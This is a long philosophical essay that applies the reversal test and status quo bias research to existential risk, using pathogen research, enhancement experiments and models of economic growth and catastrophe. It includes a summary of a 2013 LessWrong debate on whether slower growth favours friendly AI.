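Similar conditions apply to anything that a market or a regulator adjusts. For example, a road agency might lower speed limits where there are many crashes and raise them where there are few. After some decades its limits may be close to the best balance between deaths and delays, because crashes are common, the agency counts them, and it can still change the limits after each one.

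None of this holds for extinction. A company decides how much research to do based on its profits, and it would bear only a tiny share of the harm if a virus killed everyone. A regulator has the right motive but gets hardly any feedback. If the present amount of research carried a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through fifty years without a catastrophe would be 95 per cent. If the risk were ten times smaller, the chance would be 99.5 per cent, so fifty years without a catastrophe barely help to distinguish the two. People looking back at their own history will also always find that humanity has survived, however lucky they were.

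Regulators can learn from small accidents, which is useful if large accidents have the same causes, but the causes may differ. For example, an agency could reduce the number of minor infections by closing hundreds of teaching laboratories and moving the work to a few large centres. The accident record would improve, but the risk of extinction would rise if those centres then held the only strains capable of starting a pandemic.

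Tuning is therefore a good answer to the reversal test for many ordinary risks but usually a poor one for existential risks. It is most plausible when people have adjusted a variable to prevent catastrophe, as when two countries negotiate limits on nuclear weapons. Even then, the negotiators also care about money and national advantage, and they have to rely on theory to judge how many weapons would be safest.

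Janhonen (2023), in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, applies a version of the evolutionary argument to status quo bias itself. He questions Bostrom and Ord's attempt to cancel the bias, and suggests that such inborn inclinations probably have some "enduring adaptive value". That seems plausible for someone deciding whether to eat an unfamiliar mushroom. But as with a sweet tooth, the inclination's past usefulness doesn't show that it is useful now. A reluctance to change that protected small groups from poison and bad weather was never tested on pandemics or nuclear weapons, where keeping things as they are may be the dangerous choice.

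### The cost of getting there

An argument from transition costs lets someone oppose a change without claiming that the present state is the best one. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the metric system. Few people doubt that it is better than American units, but switching might cost the United States more than it would gain.

Bostrom and Ord list new school curricula, new tax rules, new games and some friction between parents and their smarter children as disruptions from raising intelligence. They consider these minor, since schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons, and a society goes through the disruption only once while the benefits last.

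If making a change adds risk, whether the change is worthwhile depends on how long its benefits last. Suppose that cutting pathogen research would add 0.5 percentage points of extinction risk during the changeover, because staff and samples would scatter, and would then lower the risk by 0.01 points a year. It would take fifty years for the cut to remove as much risk as it added. If some new technology will make all viruses harmless in thirty years, the cut will remove only 0.3 points and so will have increased the total risk. A critic can therefore say both that a world with less research has a lower annual risk and that moving to such a world would raise cumulative risk.

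Imagining that the change causes no disruption can separate these two claims. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, describes a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right. The genie would reverse every road sign and give all drivers vivid memories of having always driven on that side. Without the disruption, most people see no reason to prefer the left. The same genie could remove a tenth of the world's pathogen research overnight, with every sample safely destroyed and every scientist happily employed elsewhere. A critic who now says that the world would be safer has a directional claim and a separate worry about the transition. If the critic still says that the world would be more dangerous, the transition can't be the reason, and the critic needs another argument.

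The double reversal test is supposed to account for transition costs automatically. Christian Weidemann objected in *Towards a Heuristic for Nanoethics* (2009) that the test, though sometimes useful, can confuse matters, because the practical question about enhancement is often how the transition costs compare with the benefits.

Putting invented numbers into the story of the poisoned water supports him. Suppose that losing five points of intelligence would make people worse off by 8, gaining five would make them better off by 3, and the disruption of introducing the therapy would make them worse off by 5. When the poison arrives, they should take the therapy, because it prevents a loss of 8 and does only 5 of harm. When the poison fades, they should keep it, because the disruption has already happened and they would lose 3 by undoing it. But if no poison ever arrives, they should decline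 the therapy, because the harm of 5 is larger than the gain of 3. These answers are consistent and show no bias, yet under the double test they count as a strong case for the therapy.

The test gives the wrong answer here whenever the therapy costs between 3 and 8. If it costs less than 3, Bostrom and Ord's conclusion follows. They also imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and a recovery, that leaves people far more intelligent than today, and they ask at which point anyone should have refused. The series helps answer the worry that one enhancement would lead to another, but it doesn't help with costs, because in every round people pay for the therapy to avoid a loss.

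### Not knowing which way is safer

Another reason to leave things alone is uncertainty about what a change would do. Bostrom and Ord illustrate this with two curves, either of which might describe how good the consequences are at each value of the variable. A society that knows it isn't at the best point may still refuse a small change, because the change would leave it much worse off if the less favourable curve is the true one.

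Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty about a change applies to its gains as well as its losses. Uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are greater than the expected gains, and people tend to imagine disasters more vividly than benefits. A tribe of *Australopithecus*, the small-brained relatives of early humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are would not have been able to predict literature or music.

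When the safest amount of something is uncertain, one can average the possible risk curves and see where the average is lowest. Suppose the safest amount of research is either 40 or 60 units, with equal chances, and the risk in per cent is 5 plus a tenth of the squared distance from the safest amount. At the present amount of 50 units, the risk is 15 per cent on either curve. Moving 10 units in the right direction would cut it to 5 per cent, but nobody knows which direction is right. Averaged over the two curves, the risk is lowest at the present amount. A change of 1 unit in either direction raises it to 15.1 per cent, and a change of 10 units raises it to 25 per cent.

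The present amount is therefore the best choice on the evidence, even though it is certainly not the safest amount. This is a reasonable answer to the reversal test, and it doesn't require an explanation of why history would have settled on the right value. But anyone who gives it has to accept that less research would be as dangerous as more. They should also care a great deal about learning the true curve, since knowing it would allow a cut in risk from 15 per cent to 5.

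The answer also depends on the evidence being evenly balanced. If the chance that 40 is the safest amount were 60 per cent instead of 50, the average risk would be lowest at 48, and a small cut would help. With curves of this shape, the average risk is always lowest at the average of the possible safest amounts. A person who says "we just don't know, so leave it alone" is therefore claiming that their best estimate of the safest amount is close to the present amount. People sometimes have a reason to believe that, but often they haven't made an estimate.

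Bostrom and Ord also consider someone who is averse to risk and gives extra weight to bad outcomes. They reply that greater intelligence may remove dangers as well as create them. This depends on the facts about intelligence, but in general, risk aversion isn't a reason to prefer the present state when that state is itself dangerous.

### Attempts that backfire

Another answer to the reversal test is that attempts to change the variable tend to backfire. A person may agree that a different value of the variable would be better and still expect that trying to reach it would make things worse.

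The objection that a change would backfire differs from an objection about transition costs. Someone who objects to the cost of switching to the metric system assumes that the country would end up using it, whereas someone who expects a ban on pathogen research to backfire thinks that the research would move to secret laboratories instead of decreasing. The backfire objection also differs from uncertainty about the curve, because one can know exactly how risk varies with the amount of research and still be wrong about how a ban would change that amount.

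Backfiring is a good reason to reject changes in both directions only if it does some damage besides moving the variable the wrong way. If attempts to cut research usually increased it, and attempts to increase it usually cut it, people who wanted less research should campaign for more. Side effects can make both attempts dangerous even when less research would itself be safer. Suppose each unit of research adds 2 points of risk, and an attempt to remove one unit would also add 3 points by driving scientists to countries without inspectors. That attempt would raise the risk by 1 point overall, and an attempt to add a unit would raise it by at least 2.

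A cut backfires only if its side effects outweigh its direct benefit. Otherwise it still lowers the risk, only by less than its supporters hoped. So "it might backfire" isn't enough, just as "we can't be sure" wasn't. But it is a better answer than most, because people can often check a claim about backfiring against what happened to research, inspectors and staff when governments imposed earlier bans. Bostrom and Ord set part of the problem aside by assuming that an enhancement is medically safe, but they allow that its social and political effects remain very uncertain, and attempts at reform most often go wrong through such effects.

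Clarke argues that Bostrom and Ord need to clarify the burden of proof their test imposes. Their wording requires the objector to explain why the present position "cannot be improved" by changing the variable. Taken literally, this means showing that no change of any size, made by any method, would help. But a person who opposes a particular ban and a particular expansion needs to show only that neither is likely to help. Bostrom and Ord partly concede this when they allow an objector to cite transition costs without showing that the present position is a local optimum.

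Clarke also thinks Bostrom and Ord's characterisation of the test needs modifying. To allow for backfiring, one could ask the objector why neither *attempt* is likely to make things better, and leave open whether some other value would be an improvement. This is clearly a fairer question for decisions about policy, but it can let people avoid defending directional claims. If someone has said that more research raises the risk of extinction, the tester wants to know what they think about the amount of research, and an answer about how badly governments carry out bans doesn't tell them that. It is better to ask both questions and keep the answers separate.

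Bostrom and Ord designed the test for conflicts between intuitions, but it seems least useful when a disagreement about risk comes down to rival intuitions. Suppose one person feels that tampering with intelligence is very dangerous in either direction, and another feels that it isn't. Under the test, the first person has to give a reason for her view, and she says that tampering is too risky. The other person disagrees, so the dispute remains unresolved.

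The reversal test can change what two people are arguing about even when it can't show whose intuition is correct. This matters for existential risk, where so many estimates rest on judgement. The person who fears tampering has to believe that the danger of attempting a change is greater than whatever safety the better of the two changes would bring. She may not have thought about that comparison before, and may find that she has no view about it. The test is pointless only for someone who has already made the comparison and is sure of the answer.

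### People who would never exist and things that already do

Some people give ethical reasons for rejecting both changes. On a person-affecting view, there is no general reason to bring people with better lives into existence. Bostrom and Ord reply that hardly anyone would choose to become less intelligent by eating lead paint, and that it would be odd if losing a little intelligence were bad for a person but gaining a little did them no good. Existing people could also benefit from a cleverer younger generation that looked after them and discovered cures. Bostrom and Ord admit that a very large enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the original person. But children change enormously as they grow up, and we don't think this is bad for them.

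A person-affecting view makes extinction less bad, because people who would never be born no longer count as a loss, but it doesn't change how likely extinction is. Suppose the critic in the table adopted such a view and reduced her estimate of the loss from 1,000 to 100. One more unit of research would then add 0.2 to her expected loss from extinction and bring treatments worth 1. She would want more research, even though she would still believe, correctly, that it makes extinction more likely.

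Nebel questions whether preferring the status quo is always a mistake. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as irrational, but Nebel uses the term for any tendency to prefer a state because it is the present one, and then asks when that is irrational. Many economists think a person's reasons come entirely from what the person wants, and Nebel argues that this theory gives them no good grounds for condemning the bias. Someone who knew all the facts and thought clearly might still prefer what exists. He thinks these economists can't object that the preference is arbitrary, because that means only that nothing about the present state makes it worth preferring, and a theory based purely on people's wants can't appeal to such a fact.

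Nebel thinks status quo bias can be positively justified if some things are worth preferring regardless of what people want. He draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that we have reason to preserve valuable things even when we could replace them with something equally good or better. In the Book of Job, God allows Satan to destroy Job's family and later gives Job ten more children, but they don't make up for the ones he lost. Cohen's principle extends a similar attitude to works of art, institutions and ways of life. A critic of enhancement could then say that raising and lowering intelligence would each destroy some of the way we live now, which counts against both.

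Cohen's principle puts a kink in the curve of overall value at the present state, whatever that state is. Moving either way loses something that exists, and the loss counts for more than an equal gain, so it wouldn't be a coincidence if both directions were worse. But Nebel calls this only a "partial" rescue, since the loss may be smaller than the benefits of a change. He also warns that people may use the principle to rationalise their attachment to the present, especially where the present is unjust.

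A blog post, *Against Conservatism About Value*, objects that the principle turns a known bias into a theory. The objection has some force, because the principle and the bias predict the same behaviour. If we had ended up with the other painting, institution or way of life, a follower of Cohen would defend that instead, and so would someone who was merely biased, so a swap test can't tell them apart. But this doesn't show that the principle is false, and our reaction to the story of Job is hard to dismiss as a bias.

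Whoever is right about this, Nebel's defence applies to preferences and not to claims about what raises or lowers existential risk, because the fact that something exists and is precious is no evidence that it is safe. A person may have good reasons to love the present way of life without having any reason to think it carries less risk of extinction than a slightly different one.

### Variables that don't change alone

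Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, rejects the whole approach. He thinks Bostrom and Ord offer a false choice between believing that human nature can't be improved and supporting enhancement. He also accuses them of reversing the burden of proof. People who claim that global warming threatens society have to produce evidence, he says, but Bostrom and Ord expect people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future of enhanced humans to prove that they aren't biased. He thinks this kind of speculation wastes the public's scarce concern about ethics.

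The charge of a false choice is unfair, since Bostrom and Ord discuss several ways of opposing enhancement without believing that anything is optimal. The complaint about the burden of proof is stronger. Someone who has no opinion about enhancement, and would rather think about climate change, hasn't made a claim and has nothing to justify. But the test is aimed at people who have already said that a change would be bad. Someone who makes a directional claim, such as that pathogen research raises the risk of extinction, has likewise taken on a burden of proof, and the reverse question is only a way to find out what else they are committed to.

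Nordmann's deepest objection, made in a footnote about the double test, is that human beings are not collections of parameters that someone can optimise one at a time. He says that Bostrom and Ord ignore how far human life depends on its history. Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, similarly objects to the economic style of thinking in their argument. Bostrom and Ord had quoted an earlier article in which Birch argued that if all parents made their children more intelligent, nobody would gain, because nobody would be ahead of anyone else. The reversal test is quite effective against that argument, because if only relative position mattered, mild brain damage to every child would do no harm either.

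Nordmann's point about isolated parameters survives, and it matters for risk even if one cares nothing about the historical nature of human life. Suppose the risk of extinction depends on the amount of pathogen research, x, and on the capacity of factories to make vaccines, y. Too much research for the factories means leaks that nobody can vaccinate against. Too little means factories that don't know what to make. In per cent, let

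R(x, y) = 20 − 0.1y + 0.05(x − y)²,

and let both variables now be 50, which gives a risk of 15 per cent. If research alone rises to 60 or falls to 40, the risk goes up to 20. The present amount of research is therefore a local optimum, and not by coincidence, because people built the factories to match the research. Yet raising both to 60 lowers the risk to 14 per cent, and cutting both to 40 raises it to 16.

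A critic who rejected any change in research alone would be right, and could explain why. But the world would be safer with both more research and more factories. Within a year, only the amount of research can change, so more research and less research are both worse. Over twenty years, factories can be added too, so more research is better. The reverse question is incomplete until the tester says what else may change along with the variable, and over what period.

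## What experiments show about status quo bias and reversed choices

Failing the reversal test is a reason to suspect status quo bias only if the bias is common. Researchers have looked for the bias by keeping the options the same and changing which one people start with.

### The investment question

For *Status quo bias in decision making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave a questionnaire to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. In one question, the student has inherited money from a great-uncle and must choose one of four investments. In the neutral version, the student starts with no investment. In the others, the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four, and switching would cost almost nothing. Each student saw only one version. The table gives the percentage who chose each investment.

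| Investment | Uncle already held it | Neutral version | Uncle held another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39 | 32 | 29 |
| High-risk company | 28 | 18 | 21 |
| Treasury bills | 29 | 18 | 17 |
| Municipal bonds | 47 | 32 | 21 |

Every investment was most popular when the uncle already held it. But some of the groups had fewer than 20 students, and the gap between the first and last columns was statistically significant only for municipal bonds. Bostrom and Ord write that an option became "much more popular" as the status quo, which is too strong for this question alone. The evidence is stronger with the other questions included. Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled them and estimated that if four options each attract 25 per cent of people in a neutral version, making one of them the status quo raises its share to 38.5 per cent and lowers the others to 20.5 per cent each.

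In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans each, recruited online. They registered their plans in advance. They found a strong effect in a question about dividing a road-safety budget, good overall support for the bias in questions about jobs and investments, and little or none in a question about the colour of a new car. In the investment question, all four options were again chosen most often when presented as the status quo, but the differences for the two companies were not significant.

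The car question matters because Samuelson and Zeckhauser had used it to argue that the bias doesn't depend on describing options as gains or losses. The budget question supports the same argument and did replicate. However, they concede that students who knew so little about road safety might sensibly have kept the existing budget, assuming that someone had chosen it for good reasons. People choosing a car colour know what they like, which may be why Xiao and colleagues found so little bias in that question. The status quo may therefore have the most influence when people know least about the options, which is also when it can be sensible to defer to it. People know very little about what affects the risk of extinction, so we might expect a strong bias there too. But deferring is harder to justify if nobody chose the present amount of pathogen research with extinction in mind.

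### Electricity customers and office tenants

Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, surveyed about 1,500 electricity customers in California, who had lived with their status quo rather than read about it. Some had much more reliable service than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including their present service.

Among electricity customers with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred their current service, and only 5.7 per cent preferred the other group's less reliable service at a 30 per cent lower price. Among those with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred their current service, and only 5.8 per cent preferred the more reliable service at a 30 per cent higher price. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, say that the groups differed little in income or electricity use, but acknowledge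 that people with frequent power cuts may have learned to cope with them. If so, many customers in both groups could have been right to keep their own service.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser avoided this problem in a question about moving offices. Some students imagined working in an old building and said how much extra rent they would pay to move to a newer, better-located one. Others imagined working in the new building and said how large a rent cut they would need to move to the old one. The new landlord would pay the moving costs. The first group would pay about 10 per cent of the new building's rent for the better office, while the second wanted about 22 per cent to give it up. Since neither group had worked in either building, habit can't explain the difference.

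### Leaving the experience machine

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed Nozick's experience machine story for 72 American undergraduates. He asked them to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and to choose whether to disconnect. A third heard nothing about their real life, a third heard that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and the rest heard that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

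De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already living in Nozick's experience machine and to choose whether to disconnect. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent of those told nothing about their real life chose to disconnect, compared with 13 per cent of those told they were really prisoners and 50 per cent of those told they were really millionaires. De Brigard argues that people don't want to abandon the life they know, whether it is real or simulated. He concludes that refusing to enter the machine is not evidence that they value contact with reality.

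This conclusion goes further than his results. In Nozick's story, a love of reality and a love of the familiar are both reasons to refuse the machine. In the reversed story, a love of reality is a reason to disconnect and a love of the familiar is a reason to stay connected. The students who knew nothing about their real life split almost evenly, which suggests that both matter. The philosophers Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene had each proposed the reversed question. According to the EA Forum, they expected most people to refuse both to connect and to disconnect, and the later experiments "on the whole vindicated" this. But a small majority of the students who knew nothing about their real life chose to disconnect. With only 24 students in each group, the true share who would disconnect could be between about a third and three-quarters.

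People might also stay in the machine out of caution, since an unknown life could be terrible. De Brigard mentions risk aversion as well as status quo bias in a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). If simple caution explained the choice, more people would leave for a life of wealth than for an unknown one, but the students in the Monaco group were no more willing to disconnect. Perhaps they didn't want to lose their friends and families, even simulated ones.

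Weijers, in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), argues that reversed stories also suffer from status quo bias and other distractions, and he ran several experiments to develop a more neutral story. Starting people inside the machine biases them towards staying in it. People can also object to details unrelated to whether the experiences are real. In one version of Nozick's story, users come out every two years to choose new experiences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 9 per cent of those who refused the machine in Weijers's study said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing".

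In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) changed the device instead of the starting point. In their experiments, 29 per cent of people said they would use the machine, 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them pleasurable experiences, and 89 per cent a pill that improved their abilities. Everyone started from ordinary life, so a fixed preference for the status quo can't explain why the answers differed so much. People seem willing to give up the status quo for an alternative they like.

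### Why swapping the starting point is not asking about an opposite change

None of the experience-machine studies asked about an opposite change, because plugging in has no opposite. A researcher could run the reversal test by asking people who object to spending more hours a day in simulated worlds whether they would be better off spending fewer.

The two tests also detect different things. If someone refuses both to connect and to disconnect, the starting point has influenced at least one answer, provided that both stories involve the same two lives and switching itself has no drawbacks. Rejecting both more and fewer hours in simulated worlds is consistent, because the present number could be the best one.

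One of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions helps show how the tests differ because it involved a variable that could go up or down. Students played a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and its farmers. Three groups of 60 to 67 students were each given a different figure for how much water the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought.

| Previous amount (acre-feet) | Chose less (per cent) | Kept it (per cent) | Chose more (per cent) | Average chosen |
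|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 | 21 | 76 | 153,000 |
| 200,000 | 35 | 48 | 17 | 183,000 |
| 300,000 | 94 | 6 | 0 | 200,000 |

Students who started from a previous amount of 300,000 acre-feet gave the town 47,000 acre-feet more on average than those who started from 100,000. Samuelson and Zeckhauser attribute this to anchoring, the habit of starting from a given number and adjusting it too little.

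Yet the reversal test would have missed most of this influence. A student who raised the amount from 100,000 to 150,000 thought that more was better and less was worse, so they would have had nothing to explain. Only students who kept the previous amount rejected both an increase and a decrease. They were most common in the group that started from 200,000, which was also a popular choice among students who started elsewhere. The test would therefore have challenged many people with a fairly reasonable view, while most of those who had adjusted too little would have passed. Xiao and colleagues did not repeat the 1988 study's question, so these figures come from that study alone.

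### Caution, loss aversion, omission bias and attachment

People can keep what they have for several reasons, only some of which are mistakes. One reason is that reconsidering takes effort. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe an American pension fund whose members could change how they split their contributions between bonds and shares each year, at no cost. Only 28 per cent had ever done so, and very few of the others had a particular reason for not changing. Those without a reason would have failed the reversal test. But new members of the same age mostly chose similar splits, so the existing members' lack of a reason is not good evidence that their splits were wrong.

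Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Kahneman and colleagues put the ratio at about two to one for small or moderate sums of money. Since most changes bring both gains and losses, a loss-averse person will turn down some changes that are worth making.

Something similar could distort beliefs about risk. Suppose one more unit of pathogen research adds 3 points of risk through leaks and removes 2 through better vaccines, while cutting a unit does the reverse. The extra unit then raises risk by 1 point overall, and the cut lowers it by 1. Someone who gives added dangers double weight will calculate 6 − 2 = +4 for the increase and 4 − 3 = +1 for the cut, and wrongly conclude that both raise the risk. This mistake occurs only if the larger effect is less than twice the smaller. If leaks added 5 points, the same person would get 4 − 5 = −1 for the cut and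 pass the reversal test.

It is unclear whether people make this mistake about risk, because most of these experiments measured choices, not beliefs. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90 per cent declined to trade. They accept that this may show only that people grow fond of what they own. Kahneman and colleagues report a study of 63 students, half of whom had received a pen. Offered a choice between a pen and two chocolate bars, 56 per cent of the pen owners chose the pen, compared with 24 per cent of the others. The owners had not rated pens as more attractive than the others had, so they seem to have chosen the pen because they disliked giving it up. Similarly, people might resist any change in the amount of pathogen research without believing that the present amount is safest.

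Omission bias is a preference for harm from doing nothing over a smaller harm from acting. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that it may explain some findings that researchers had attributed to status quo bias. It also creates a problem for their double reversal test, because someone with omission bias will decline to add new poison to the water, whatever they think about intelligence.

### From groups of people to a claim about risk

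The experiments give good grounds for suspecting that people generally favour the status quo, but they are much weaker evidence about any one person. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's estimate for four equally popular options implies that about two-thirds of the people who keep the status quo would probably have chosen it anyway. The electricity survey suggests a much stronger bias, unless habit explains the result. Neither figure shows how likely a particular critic of pathogen research is to be biased, and a biased critic may still be right about the risk.

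None of these experiments measured whether asking the reverse question improves people's judgement. A fair trial could use questions with known answers, such as how various speed limits affected road deaths. Researchers would ask a random half of the participants the reverse question, then compare the accuracy of the two halves. They would also need to count people who gave up a correct answer under pressure from the reverse question. After their experiment, Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that students accepted that the bias existed but doubted they had it themselves. A specific question might therefore work better than a general warning, but that also needs testing.

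None of these experiments asked about extinction. The closest is a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, which Bostrom and Ord use to illustrate loss aversion. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, only 22 per cent chose it. So wording can change people's choices about hundreds of deaths, but this doesn't show how they judge what makes extinction more likely.

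Wishful thinking can also distort beliefs about risk, but the reversal test catches it only by accident. A virologist who wants a bigger laboratory may persuade herself that more pathogen research would make extinction less likely. She will then also say that less research would make it more likely. Her answers are consistent, so she passes the test, even if both come from what she wants. The test would catch her only if she wanted things to stay as they are, perhaps because her laboratory has enough money and an expansion would bring in rivals. Asking other virologists who have nothing to gain from a bigger laboratory would be more useful.

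## Economic growth: informal arguments and mathematical models

Economic growth brings dangerous technologies sooner, but also the wealth and knowledge that people could use to control them. People who worry about extinction have therefore disagreed about whether faster growth makes it more or less likely. They disagree partly because "growth" can mean how advanced the economy is or how fast it is advancing, and these can affect risk in opposite ways.

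### Yudkowsky's case for slower growth

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked LessWrong readers whether slow growth might be good news. As a first approximation, he still held the view he had grown up with, that growth greatly improves people's lives. But he expected the long-term future to depend on a race between friendly AI (FAI), which would keep good goals even while it improved itself, and unfriendly AI, which would not.

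Yudkowsky thought that friendly AI needed a long chain of insights, each building on the one before. If there are thirty such insights, a hundred researchers can't find them a hundred times as fast as one, because nobody can start on the tenth until somebody has found the ninth. He thought that many people working separately could cobble together an unfriendly AI, and that computing power would help them more than it would help friendly AI researchers. A growing economy supplies more researchers and more computers, so it should speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI. He said he would rather unfriendly AI were due in 2055 than in 2035.

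He expected people to reply that growth also gives altruists more money to spend on friendly AI. He answered that it gives the rest of the field more money too, and that the rest of the field can use it more easily. He asked only whether a good person should avoid opportunities to promote growth. He didn't propose slowing the economy, because he thought most attempts would have tiny effects and many would be risky.

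### Replies that reversed the question

The commenter jmmcd said that this sounded like status quo bias, and asked whether the same person should seize opportunities to slow growth if it were already two percentage points higher. This is a form of the swap test, and Yudkowsky's claim about risk passes it easily, since someone who thinks slower growth is safer at 3 per cent will presumably think so at 5. But that person still needs a reason to decline to help growth without also trying to hinder it. jmmcd considered two. The first was that attempts to slow growth might achieve little and harm the person's other projects, but jmmcd thought the same was true of attempts to speed it up. The second was that an organisation that wanted political respectability couldn't be seen to advocate sabotage. This is a good reason, but it concerns reputation rather than extinction.

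Another commenter, CronoDAS, pointed out that a world stuck forever with the technology of the Roman Empire would never face unfriendly AI, but that this wouldn't make such a world good. Yudkowsky replied with the opposite extreme, writing that if everyone received impossibly powerful computers, "we'd die within hours". He doubted that implausible extremes were a good way to argue. A third commenter, cody-bryce, thought permanent Roman technology wasn't so implausible, because the rapid progress of recent centuries might have been a fluke.

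Yudkowsky was right that the extremes were implausible, but the main problem is that an argument from an extreme can't settle his question, which was whether growth of 1 per cent or 4 per cent would be safer. CronoDAS also changed the subject from risk to value, objecting only that a world safe from AI need not be a good one.

The Roman example also concerns the level of development rather than its speed. In a later comment on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky explained that he was asking whether the world would be better prepared if the development of 1913 to 2013 had finished ten years sooner, in 2003, not whether today's world would be wiser if it were poorer.

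Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thought that the faster-growing world would probably be better off. He argued that growth speeds up the things people are trying to do, but speeds up wars and accidents less, and natural disasters not at all. A faster-growing world therefore has fewer wars before it reaches any given technology. Yudkowsky replied that it also has less time to develop deep theories and to spread a movement of people who care about the problem.

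Christiano had also listed five assumptions behind Yudkowsky's argument. He gave each at most an even chance of being true, and all five together less than a 1 per cent chance. Yudkowsky objected that one can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough conditions.

Katja Grace, another participant, doubted that growth had the effect Yudkowsky described, because she thought economic progress should make work in a given area less parallel. Christiano agreed, since with growth each person gets more done while the number of people stays about the same, so each does a larger part of the work. This objection is serious if better tools speed up thinking itself, but weaker if they mostly speed up calculation, because faster computers don't make a mathematician's chain of insights much shorter. Yudkowsky said the debate had made him question his conclusion, though not yet reject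 it.

### Why moving faster along a fixed path can't raise total risk

Christiano's point about wars has a mathematical counterpart. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a model in which the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Inventions of every kind count towards A, from engineered viruses to vaccines, so δ(A) may rise over some stretches and fall over others, but it is always above zero. Technology advances without limit. Cumulative risk is the integral over all future time

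X = ∫ δ(A(t)) dt,

and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−X). If X is infinite, that chance is zero. The model leaves out natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts, whose hazard Trammell and Aschenbrenner put, following an earlier estimate, below one in 870,000 a year.

The next step is to add up the risk by technology level instead of by date. Let v(A) be the speed at which technology advances when it is at level A. Crossing a small step dA then takes dA/v(A) years, so

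X = ∫ (δ(A)/v(A)) dA,

where the integral runs over every level from the present one upwards. The world has to cross the same levels whatever its speed, and speed appears only in the denominator. If X is finite, going faster over any stretch makes it smaller. If X is infinite, a catastrophe is certain anyway, so going faster can't make it more likely. A permanent acceleration might even make X finite.

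For example, suppose that the world must pass through four risky stages of 50 years each, with hazards of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 0.3 per cent a year, and is safe afterwards. Cumulative risk is 50 × 0.019 = 0.95, which gives a 39 per cent chance of survival. At double speed each stage lasts 25 years, cumulative risk is 0.475, and the chance of survival is 62 per cent. At half speed the chance is 15 per cent. If progress stops for ever in any of the four stages, the chance is zero. The table gives the percentage chance that the world has survived up to various dates.

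| Course | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 150 | Year 200 | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half speed | 95 | 90 | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Present speed | 95 | 74 | 45 | 39 | 39 |
| Double speed | 86 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Stopped in the first stage | 95 | 90 | 86 | 82 | 0 |

The world at double speed reaches the dangerous stages sooner, so until about year 117 it is more likely to have destroyed itself than the world at present speed. People living through those years would have good evidence for the correct conclusion that acceleration had raised the hazard. A world that stopped in the first stage would, for the next 950 years, be more likely to still exist than one at present speed.

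In this example, faster growth therefore raises the risk of a catastrophe within a hundred years but lowers the risk that one ever happens. The reverse of each claim is also true, so one person defending the first claim and another defending the second could both pass the reversal test and still think they disagreed.

"More advanced technology" is also ambiguous. If the world borrowed third-stage technology for one year during the first stage and then gave it back, it would face a hazard of 1 per cent that year instead of 0.1 per cent and gain nothing later. If it permanently jumped ahead by a year, it would skip a year of danger. Going backwards is similarly ambiguous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly hazard might be much lower than today's, but people would largely have to relive the nuclear standoffs and other dangers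 of the past century. A world sent back to Roman technology would have even more to repeat, unless it stayed there for ever, as in CronoDAS's comment. Even then, it would be safe only if Roman technology carried no risk.

### When safety depends on the date

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge two limits to this argument for speed. It gives no reason to think that the hazard will ever fall, and it applies only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together.

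Real growth is seldom so balanced. In the 2013 discussion, a commenter called Kawoomba pointed out that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost anything can affect it more than growth does. For example, a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth but greatly speed up research with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which acceleration is disastrous. The hazard is A(t) × x(t), where x(t) = (1 + t)^(−2) stands for policies and tools that make the world safer as time passes, however fast technology moves. Technology follows A(t) = (1 + t)^k, so a higher k means faster growth, and cumulative risk is

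X = ∫ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt.

X equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and is infinite otherwise. With k = 0.5, X is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 per cent. With k = 1.5, a catastrophe is certain. With k = 0, which means no growth, the chance of survival is 37 per cent. Stopping growth is therefore the safest of the three courses in this model, although it was fatal in the first.

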